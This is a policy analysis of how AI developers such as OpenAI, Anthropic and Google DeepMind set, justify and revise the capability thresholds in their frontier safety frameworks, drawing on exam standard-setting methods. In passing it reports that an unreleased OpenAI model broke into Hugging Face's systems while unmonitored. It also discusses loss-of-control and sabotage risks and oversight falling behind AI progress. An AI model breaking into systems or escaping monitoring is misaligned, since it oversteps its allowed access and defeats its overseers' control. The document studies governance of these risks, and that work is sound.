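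OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI worries that one person could then cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. It considers novel attacks the most serious because they are unpredictable and scarce.

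OpenAI has already applied this definition in *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws. The announcement repeats the threshold and gives evidence that Astra met it, but adds no argument for drawing the line there and doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

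OpenAI rates a model High for AI self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The company says it will need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model becomes Critical, so it set an earlier milestone by which those investments should be well advanced.

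Outsiders could test this argument if they knew how long the preparations take and how quickly models move from High to Critical, but the framework gives neither estimate. If the preparations took 18 months and models went from High to Critical in six, the High threshold would come a year too late. This matters now because GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for self-improvement, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

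OpenAI rates a model Critical for AI self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks. The company fears that new abilities and risks would then appear faster than its oversight could identify and handle them. That is a sensible basis for a threshold, since the relevant limit is how fast people can supervise. But OpenAI does not show that its oversight would cope with a threefold speed-up and fail at a fivefold one, and Anthropic requires only a doubling.

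### Why five criteria do not choose a level

OpenAI gives fuller reasons for which risks it tracks than for where it draws the lines. It tracks a category only if the category meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path by which the ability could cause severe harm.
- Evaluations can measure abilities that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with existing tools such as those of 2021.
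- The harm would occur at once, or nobody could feasibly reverse it.

OpenAI stopped tracking political persuasion under the framework because the risk did not fit these criteria. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

But a category can meet all five criteria wherever OpenAI puts the threshold. OpenAI could add safeguards when a model can help a doctoral student, an undergraduate or someone who left school at 16 carry out a biological attack. In each case, there would be a plausible path from the model to an attack, and the resulting epidemic would be just as severe and just as hard to reverse. The criteria show that biology needs a threshold but not where it should be, much as the dangers of bad legal advice show that lawyers need an exam but not what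 the passing score should be.

The "net new" criterion comes closest to specifying a level, because it rules out thresholds so low that a model would add nothing to the tools of 2021. It sets a lower bound on where the threshold can sit on Kane's dose-response curve, but the other criteria do little to narrow the range above that bound.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and the other companies

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber level uses the same phrase for high-impact cyberattacks. AI research has two levels. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially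 faster than the historical rate, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Google DeepMind says it sets these levels by tracing the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities needed to follow each one. This is the right kind of reason because it explains why the threshold is not lower, since a model without those abilities could not follow the path. Outsiders would need to see the analysis of each path to know whether the minimum is correct. "Expected harm" is also better than most wording because it combines the probability of harm with its severity, but without a figure for "severe scale", readers cannot tell how much expected harm is too much.

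Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts with the catastrophes the company wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. Meta then describes scenarios that could lead to them and assesses what a model would contribute. A model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of these scenarios and Meta cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Meta would then stop development. A model is at the high level if it gives significant help but does not enable the whole scenario, and Meta would not release it.

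This method makes the danger unusually specific, as Kane recommended. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own five criteria. The word "uniquely" is meant to exclude harm that people could do anyway, but it also excludes a lot of harm that a model makes more likely. Suppose one in 20 attempts at an attack succeeds without the model and eight in 20 succeed with it. The model has made success eight times as likely, but it has not uniquely enabled the attack, because some attempts already succeeded without it. Meta's model also stops being unique once a competitor releases a model with the same ability.

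Amazon's February 2025 framework sets its weapons threshold at the point where a model's expert-level instruction would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a weapon. A model reaches the cyber threshold if a moderately skilled attacker could use it to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. The word "reliably" makes the weapons threshold harder to reach than one based on significant help, because a model could greatly improve a novice's chances even if most attempts would still fail.

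Two companies nearly replace the threshold with a test result. Magic, which builds coding models, committed to running a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once a model scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. In August 2025 xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with weapons. That figure measures how often the model refuses, not how dangerous its answers would be if someone got past the refusals.

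The table compares the reasons for the main thresholds.

| Company | Threshold | Stated reason | Choice left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons | None for the level | Why undergraduates, and how much help |
| Anthropic | Replacing a leading specialist in developing novel weapons | Scarce expertise is the main barrier | Evidence that it is |
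| Anthropic | AI progress doubles, or models can replace the research staff | Marks the start of self-reinforcing acceleration | Why a factor of two |
| OpenAI | High, biology: help for novices with known threats | Attacks become more likely and frequent | Why help for experts does not count |
| OpenAI | Critical, biology: novel threats, or production without humans | Millions of deaths and few defences | Why partial help is tolerable |
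| OpenAI | High, cyber: removes limits on the scale of attacks | May upset the balance with defenders | How much more defenders can absorb |
| OpenAI | Critical, cyber: unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or novel attacks from a broad goal | One person could cause a catastrophe | How many systems |
| OpenAI | High, self-improvement: a mid-career assistant for every researcher | Leaves time to prepare for Critical | How much time is needed |
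| OpenAI | Critical, self-improvement: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Oversight could not keep up | Why a factor of five |
| Google DeepMind | Help that adds expected harm at severe scale | Minimum ability needed for a path to harm | What scale is severe |
| Meta | Uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Excludes harm possible without the model | Why large partial help is not critical |

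### Deaths, dollars and missing probabilities

Some companies attach numbers to the harms they want to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set the bar this high because the gravest risks should receive attention in proportion to their size. xAI's August 2025 framework sets the line at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk without numbers, as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The only real event it uses for comparison is COVID-19.

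These numbers seem unlikely to come from a common principle. If the deaths and the dollars in each definition are meant to be equally bad, xAI's figures work out to about $10 million per death. OpenAI's work out to something like $100 million, taking 2,000 deaths and $200 billion as an example.

More seriously, none of these figures comes with a probability, and a risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability. Suppose two companies both want to prevent attacks that kill 1,000 people, but one accepts a 1 per cent chance of such an attack each year and the other accepts a chance of one in a million. The first accepts ten expected deaths a year, while the second accepts one every thousand years, so the first tolerates 10,000 times as much risk. If both have the same safeguards, the second should set much lower capability thresholds.

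The frameworks describe acceptable risk in vague terms. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that individuals and small teams not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. To judge whether a threshold is too high, a reader would have to guess how much risk these words permit.

### What the law makes companies write down

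Some laws now require part of this disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds, but not to show that they are set at the right level. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, imposes similar duties. The European code of practice requires more of the companies that sign it. They must describe and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, including the measurable tiers they use, and define those tiers at least partly by what the model can do.

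*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for all three sets of rules. The laws are therefore not independent support for the companies' approach.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's compliance document for California and the European Union. It has three tiers each for weapons and cyberattacks. Tiers 2 and 3 correspond to the High and Critical thresholds and mostly repeat their wording, and Tier 1 is a new, lower tier. The document also gives examples for each tier. In the Tier 2 example for weapons, the model's help resembles direct conversation with a subject-matter expert and enables successful troubleshooting. Minor help to experts belongs in Tier 1.

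The examples make the thresholds easier to apply but do little to justify them. The compliance document omits the "associated risk" that the Preparedness Framework describes beside each threshold. When OpenAI (2026) published the compliance document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. For European purposes, the compliance document is only a public summary of a longer one, so regulators may be able to read reasons that the public cannot.

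OpenAI also has three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern the risks of self-improvement. It lists no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, explaining that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

OpenAI's two documents also define serious harm differently. The compliance document follows California's law and includes risks of more than 50 deaths (the law also counts serious injuries) or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's figures are thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. The compliance document's figures are lower by a factor of at least 40 in lives and 200 in money, yet the two documents' descriptions of what a dangerous model can do are almost the same.

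OpenAI could argue that harm rises very steeply with ability, so a model that could help someone kill 50 people might be nearly as capable as one that could help kill thousands, and one threshold would serve for both. That might be true of a contagious virus, where the hard part is making it at all. It is much less plausible for cyberattacks, whose damage ranges from one company's losses to the failure of a power grid. OpenAI does not make this argument for either, and without it the harm figures do not explain where the thresholds are.

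To decide whether a risk is acceptable, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, adds a safety margin and documents its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. When it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra on this basis more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical. But OpenAI uses these procedures to judge whether a particular model is safe enough, given where the thresholds are. The document does not give OpenAI's probability estimates or the highest probability the company would accept.

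Anthropic also keeps legal compliance separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves definitions with specific figures, such as California's, to other documents. The 50 deaths in California's definition therefore play no part in the policy's four thresholds.

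## Procedural evidence: who set the thresholds, by what method, and how they were changed

When a company does not explain why it set a threshold where it did, readers can still ask whether it used a sound process. A licensing board can usually say how many judges sat on its panel, how it picked them, what instructions it gave them and who adopted the final passing score. AI companies publish much about who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but very little about who set the threshold.

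### Who can move a threshold

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The trust is a small group who choose some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. Anthropic describes this procedure in one sentence and uses it for every change, whether a new threshold or a minor rewording.

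The officer also approves decisions to develop and release models, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The same person can therefore propose a threshold, interpret its wording and help rule on a model that comes close to it. The chief executive also takes part in both the proposal and the ruling. The board's approval is a real check on this, but the trust only advises on changes to thresholds. It has more say over some other matters. It must approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers and, together with the board, any risk report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

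OpenAI gives a larger role to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group approves the threat models from which OpenAI derives its thresholds, and it reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations on them. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can act without the group, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

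OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, as exam panels do, but the executives who can overrule it are also responsible for selling the model. OpenAI does not say in the framework how many people sit on the group, who they are or whether they vote.

OpenAI has a fuller procedure for changing its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness, the general counsel and several other executives may propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to two boards for oversight and, as California's Senate Bill 53 requires, publishes them with its justifications within 30 days. The law has therefore produced a better record of changes than OpenAI promises for the Preparedness Framework, but a company has to publish this kind of justification only when it changes a threshold.

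Accounts differ on who does this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named several internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, that could review and approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold, a warning level set below the critical one. The framework gave much less detail about how the company had chosen the critical levels.

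### Outside experts

OpenAI says it draws on academic researchers, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate" when it assesses risks. It does not say how many people it consulted about its thresholds, how it chose them, what it asked them or where they disagreed. Anthropic's policy omits these details too. On its updates page, Anthropic credits readers with spotting an ambiguity in one threshold, but they spotted it after the company had published the threshold.

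A useful record can be short. Suppose a company asked 12 specialists in biology and security how much training a person should have before a model's help counts as dangerous. Eight chose an undergraduate degree, two chose no training and two chose a doctorate. From a published tally, readers would learn that the undergraduate level had support and that some specialists wanted a lower one. Without a tally, nobody outside the company can tell whether the choice was nearly unanimous or the chief executive made it over everyone's objections.

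Companies have good reason to keep parts of such discussions secret, because a detailed account of how to make a weapon could help somebody do it. But that does not explain why a company would withhold the number of experts, how it selected them or how their opinions divided, since none of this reveals anything about weapons.

Anthropic already has rules for independent outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead and have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may not have family, romantic or household ties with its staff. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for public comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with the report's key claims.

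These rules apply to reviews of risk reports. Anthropic requires a full review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. Anthropic doesn't ask reviewers whether its thresholds are in the right place. A panel chosen under the same rules and asked that question would supply much of the missing procedural evidence.

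OpenAI's newest arrangement has a similar focus. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it is bringing in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This could greatly improve decisions about particular models without changing the thresholds.

### Judging a model against the threshold

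The procedures for judging a model are much more detailed. OpenAI first runs automated tests on each model that its framework covers. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include laboratory studies, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities, or tests by outside organisations. Employees can request a summary of the results and the group's recommendation.

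OpenAI chooses the cut-offs for the automated tests in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds". This is good practice because nobody can then adjust a cut-off to suit a particular score. But the cut-offs alone do not decide the outcome, because the group also weighs the rest of the evidence. The framework also does not list the cut-offs' values.

Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report, collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders, and send the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for a decision. The board and the trust then receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism. At least 200 employees can read an unredacted copy of the report. About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside organisation to check whether it followed its main procedures, but this reviewer does not judge the outcomes.

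Until October 2024, Anthropic's board approved the tests in advance. The company said it ended this because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. It had already replaced the autonomy tasks specified in its policy with others it thought better, even though the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. Anthropic disclosed this in a review of its first year under the policy, and also reported that one round of evaluations had finished three days late. These lapses were small, and Anthropic's willingness to report them makes its other procedural claims more believable.

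All of this helps support the descriptive assumption, that the company's verdict matches its description of a dangerous ability, but it does little to support the policy assumption. Similarly, if an examining board marked every paper twice and published its marking rules, candidates would still be entitled to ask who decided what a lawyer needs to know.

### Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its thresholds since 2023 and has published a changelog. METR lists a plan for updating the policy as a common element of safety frameworks. A changelog with reasons is more useful than a plan because readers can check the reasons against the changes. The table covers the threshold changes, including one for which Anthropic gave no reason.

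| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to survive and copy itself independently no longer triggers safeguards, only further testing | The level first chosen did not call for stronger safeguards |
| October 2024 | New threshold for advancing AI research | Progress could outpace evaluation, and might warn of automation in other fields |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than the existing safeguards |
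| March 2025 | AI research threshold split into automating an entry-level researcher and dramatically accelerating progress | The same |
| February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with a sabotage threshold and without the entry-level research one | Preset levels were ambiguous, and the hardest safeguards need collective action |
| February 2026 | Cyberattacks no longer listed for investigation | None |
| April 2026 | "Double" means overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
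| May 2026 | Novel weapons threshold reworded | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| July 2026 | A steady pace kept up by AI does not count as acceleration | The threshold should mark the onset of self-reinforcing progress |

In an unusually frank 2024 entry on self-copying, Anthropic wrote that it had made this ability a trigger in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. The original threshold was therefore a placeholder, and replacing it was reasonable. But Anthropic did not publish the evidence that persuaded it the ability was less dangerous at that level than it had assumed.

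In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. That promise had protected against setting a threshold after seeing what a model could do. Anthropic objected that thresholds do not come in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Revision is now at least planned. But an upgrade usually happens because a model has reached a threshold or come close, so Anthropic will review its thresholds when it knows most about which of them its models are approaching.

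The treatment of cyberattacks is the weakest part of the record. Anthropic's 2024 policy listed destructive cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards, but did not set a threshold. The current policy still sets no threshold and no longer calls for the investigation. Anthropic gives no reason for this in the changelog or in the post announcing the rewrite, to which the changelog refers readers. It may have had a good one, such as a belief that cyberattacks rarely cause the kind of irreversible catastrophe the policy covers, but outsiders cannot check an unstated reason against the advances that models have since made in hacking.

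### Two weeks in February

The most suspiciously timed change was Anthropic's removal of its threshold for entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. A new policy without the threshold took effect on 24 February.

If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. But Anthropic had already promised a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its verdict. The new sabotage threshold also calls for a similar argument from developers as soon as sabotage becomes plausible, so dropping the old threshold saved Anthropic little work. It did remove an early milestone,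 because a model could now automate the work of junior researchers without reaching any threshold for automated research. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier thresholds may be sensible.

The larger change that February was to what Anthropic does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now treats the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, partly because one company may be unable to achieve some of them alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that the highest of its five levels of protection for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

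That is more honest than quietly lowering the requirements, but the difficulty of complying is not evidence of where danger begins. A licensing board that could not find enough examiners to test surgeons might have to change its system, but it would have learned nothing new about how skilled a surgeon needs to be. Anthropic's other reason, that preset levels turned out to be ambiguous, is relevant to the thresholds because a description that experts cannot apply is a poor standard.

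The April and July revisions responded to that kind of ambiguity. The February wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one. This could have meant that researchers had become twice as productive, which may happen well before overall progress doubles. In April, Anthropic chose the more demanding meaning, that overall progress must double. It said on its updates page that the change did not significantly alter the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" intended to reflect what it had meant all along. In July it ruled out the case in which AI merely keeps progress from slowing. Both decisions have a rationale and make the threshold harder to reach.

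Anthropic's stated reason for the May change to the novel weapons threshold is too short to assess. The company published a marked-up copy, so anyone can compare the old and new wording, but it did not explain what the old wording had missed. The updates page has no marked-up copy for the March 2025 version, which added one threshold and split another.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI introduced its framework as a "living document" in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). In February 2025, it told governments that a revision would refine its risk thresholds (OpenAI, 2025), and it released Version 2 that April. OpenAI therefore announced the revision in advance, but in the announcement it did not say which thresholds might change or ask for comments on them.

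Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in the company's decisions, and defined High and Critical by the risks they create. It also split up the model autonomy category. AI self-improvement remained a tracked risk with its own thresholds because, OpenAI said, it needed separate evaluations and could cause rapid acceleration that is hard to follow. OpenAI made the abilities to act for long periods without direction and to survive independently research subjects because it considered the threat models for them too immature. Anthropic had demoted the same survival ability six months earlier.

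The most controversial change was the removal of persuasion; OpenAI did not even make it a research category. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the removal in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation. Version 1 had set the Critical level for persuasion at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that this need did not relieve the company of responsibility.

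The procedure gives further grounds for doubt because OpenAI introduced its five criteria for tracking a risk in the same document that removed persuasion for failing to meet them. OpenAI may have settled on the criteria first and then found that persuasion did not fit, or it may equally have decided to drop persuasion and then written criteria that excluded it. The published record is consistent with either explanation. OpenAI could have ruled out the second by publishing the criteria a few months earlier and inviting comments before applying them.

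In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman thought the revised framework was clearer about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. But he was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones, and complained that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

xAI changed its thresholds at an earlier stage. The framework it adopted in August 2025 left out thresholds that its February draft had contained. A company breaks no promise by changing a draft, and drafts exist partly so that people can find mistakes in them. But readers who had seen a threshold and then could not find it still needed to know whether xAI had judged it wrong, unmeasurable or merely inconvenient.

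### The rewrite of 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release and to better reflect future models. This plan also followed a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, noted that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company had underestimated the model that escaped and had not been monitoring it.

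When OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, it applied almost exactly the definition it had published in April 2025. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It did not use the coming rewrite to change the threshold so that Astra would fall below it, and in November it was still using the 2025 levels to assess GPT-6.2.

But the rules for models above the Critical threshold were unfinished. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. Instead, it paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and decided which safeguards to require while Astra was on hold. It published a description of the required safeguards together with its conclusion that Astra's were sufficient.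 Two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model, less than four weeks after the first warning.

In exam terms, OpenAI kept the passing score fixed but only decided what the result would mean after the candidate had taken the test. This is partly excusable, because OpenAI probably learned a lot about the necessary safeguards by studying Astra and the Hugging Face breach. It also took on burdens it could have avoided by reading the word "many" in the definition more strictly. Still, the people deciding how much protection was enough knew which model their decision would affect and how much each week of delay would cost.

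### Do thresholds move because models approach them?

Companies tend to revise their thresholds when models come close, and this alone is weak evidence of bad faith. An honest company would do the same, because few people argue about what "double the rate of progress" means while the question is hypothetical. Suppose a company acting in good faith revises a threshold 80 per cent of the time when a model approaches it, and a company looking for an escape does so 90 per cent of the time. Seeing a revision then multiplies the odds of bad faith by only

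0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1

The direction of the change is more informative. If honest revisions make a threshold harder to reach half the time and self-serving ones do so 90 per cent of the time, each revision that makes it harder multiplies the odds of self-serving motives by 1.8. Anthropic's April and July revisions both made the threshold harder to reach. Two independent revisions would multiply the odds by about 3.2, but these were not independent because they clarified the same definition. A reader who began with little suspicion should therefore be only somewhat more suspicious.

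Some evidence points the other way. When Anthropic added the sabotage threshold, it set the level low enough to apply to systems already in heavy use inside AI companies. In May 2025 it adopted stronger protections against biological misuse while unsure whether a model required them. Earlier that month, however, it had narrowed the associated security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that too few employees could carry out such a theft to affect the risk much. OpenAI applied its Critical cyber definition as written, at considerable expense.

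The record therefore suggests that a threshold can keep its wording for years while the commitments attached to it weaken. Before its models reached the higher thresholds, Anthropic loosened its commitments about what it would do once they crossed them. OpenAI completed its own commitments only once a model had reached the threshold. This worry is narrower than the charge that companies raise a threshold whenever a model is about to cross it, which the record doesn't support.

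### When judges see the results first

Companies have a strong case for revising thresholds as they learn. In 2023 most models could only chat, and companies writing the first frameworks had to guess which later abilities would matter. A company should not keep a threshold it now believes is too high, or spend its safety staff's time on one that measures nothing dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health changed the definition of overweight as clinical evidence accumulated, and few people would have preferred it to keep the old definition for consistency.

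Between rounds of rating, the organisers of many Angoff panels show the judges how real candidates performed, and sometimes what share would fail under the provisional score. If that score would fail 90 per cent of a class of competent graduates, the judges have probably misjudged the questions. Specialists generally accept showing judges these data if the organisers planned it, told every judge the same things and kept the ratings from before and after.

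A method devised by the Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee limits how far results can move the score. Before seeing any, judges state the lowest and highest passing scores they would accept, and the lowest and highest failure rates. Suppose they settle on scores from 60 to 75 and failure rates from 10 to 30 per cent. The organisers draw a straight line from a score of 60 with 30 per cent failing to a score of 75 with 10 per cent failing:

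acceptable failure rate = 30 − (20/15) × (score − 60)

They then find the score at which the actual failure rate meets this line. If 22 per cent of candidates score below 66, the passing score is 66, because the line also gives 22 per cent at that score. Weaker candidates would lower the passing score and stronger ones would raise it, but it stays between 60 and 75 as long as the two lines cross within the agreed limits.

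AI companies have no failure rate to use in this way, but they could still set the limits first. Anthropic could state now that it might move its research threshold anywhere between a 50 per cent increase in the pace of progress and a doubling, and name the kinds of evidence that would justify a move. A later revision within those limits would then look like a response to evidence, and Anthropic would need a much better explanation for one outside them.

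The larger difference is that an exam panel sees the results of thousands of strangers, while a company sees the result of its own product. The nearest exam equivalent is a judge who proposes a new passing score after learning that their own child just missed the old one. The judge might be right about the score, but the board would want somebody else to decide and would probably apply the change only to later candidates.

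A company could easily take similar precautions. With each revision, it could publish whether the new wording would change any existing model's classification. It could also apply the stricter version to any model it had already begun to test. If Anthropic had done this in February 2026, it would have had to keep judging Claude Opus 4.6 and its immediate successors against the entry-level research threshold for a while, and readers could have seen whether dropping that threshold made any difference.

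## Internal evidence: whether a threshold gives the same verdict twice

Keeping an old threshold helps only if different groups of experts, or the same group at different times, would apply it the same way. The leading AI companies have published very little evidence of this, but several decisions in 2026 show what happens when a model gets close to a threshold.

### The error in a line

An invented example shows what a company could publish. Nine experts read the description of a dangerous ability. Each says what score, on a 100-point test, a model that only just has the ability would get. Their answers average 60, with a standard deviation of 12. The standard error of that average is

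12 ÷ √9 = 4

If the company kept drawing new panels of nine from the same pool of experts, roughly two thirds of them would put the line between 56 and 64, and about 95 per cent would put it between 52 and 68. (With so few judges, a careful statistician would widen the second range by about a point at each end.)

If missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, the company might start its safeguards two standard errors below the average, at 52. A model that scored 55 would then get stronger protection even though the panel's best guess is that it isn't dangerous. Adding judges narrows the gap slowly. The company would need 36 judges to halve the standard error.

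The formula also leaves something out. It measures how much the nine disagree with one another, and colleagues at one company may all lean the same way. Suppose this shared leaning shifts a company's panels up or down with a standard deviation of 6 points. It would not show in the spread of the nine answers at all, but the full error would be

√(4² + 6²) ≈ 7.2

and the cautious line would drop to about 46. Only a panel from outside the company could reveal this part of the error.

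The model's own score is uncertain too. Suppose changes in wording and settings give it a standard error of 3 points, and the panel's standard error is again 4. The standard error of the gap between the score and the line is then √(3² + 4²) = 5. A model that scores 55 is one standard error below a line at 60, so there is about a one-in-six chance that it belongs above the line.

The most direct check is to repeat the exercise with a second panel. If each panel's score has a standard error of 4 points, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. If the second panel chose 66, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a choice of 75 would suggest that the two panels had understood the description differently.

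A company that relies on overall judgment instead of a score could give two groups the same evaluation results for twelve models and count how often their verdicts match. Agreement on the models near the threshold matters most. If ten of the twelve are obviously harmless, the groups can agree on 83 per cent of the models and still disagree about both of the uncertain ones.

### A policy without error bars

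Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives no spread of expert opinion and no standard error for any of its four thresholds. OpenAI does not disclose the size of its Safety Advisory Group or any of the group's votes, so nobody outside the company could calculate these figures for its thresholds either.

Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Until governments arrange that, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do some of the work. An auditor who judged several companies by one standard would also produce the repeated verdicts that are now missing.

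Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a rough equivalent of the cautious line at 52. The company aimed to design tests that a model would trigger before it became dangerous, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms using it. It planned to retest whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the tests would therefore have at most four times as much effective compute at the next round, which left a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 before the danger point.

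Anthropic dropped the buffer in its 2024 rewrite, along with its prespecified tests. It probably could not have kept the buffer without them, because a fixed margin has to be measured from a fixed point. The figure of six also assumed that dangerous abilities grow with effective compute at a predictable rate, which would be difficult to show for something like laboratory skill. These are good reasons to distrust that number but weaker reasons to state no margin at all, since a company that is less sure where danger begins needs more room for error.

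### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not say with confidence whether they had crossed it. It said the science of evaluation was too undeveloped to settle such questions.

Anthropic gave the example of biology, where it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biological tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

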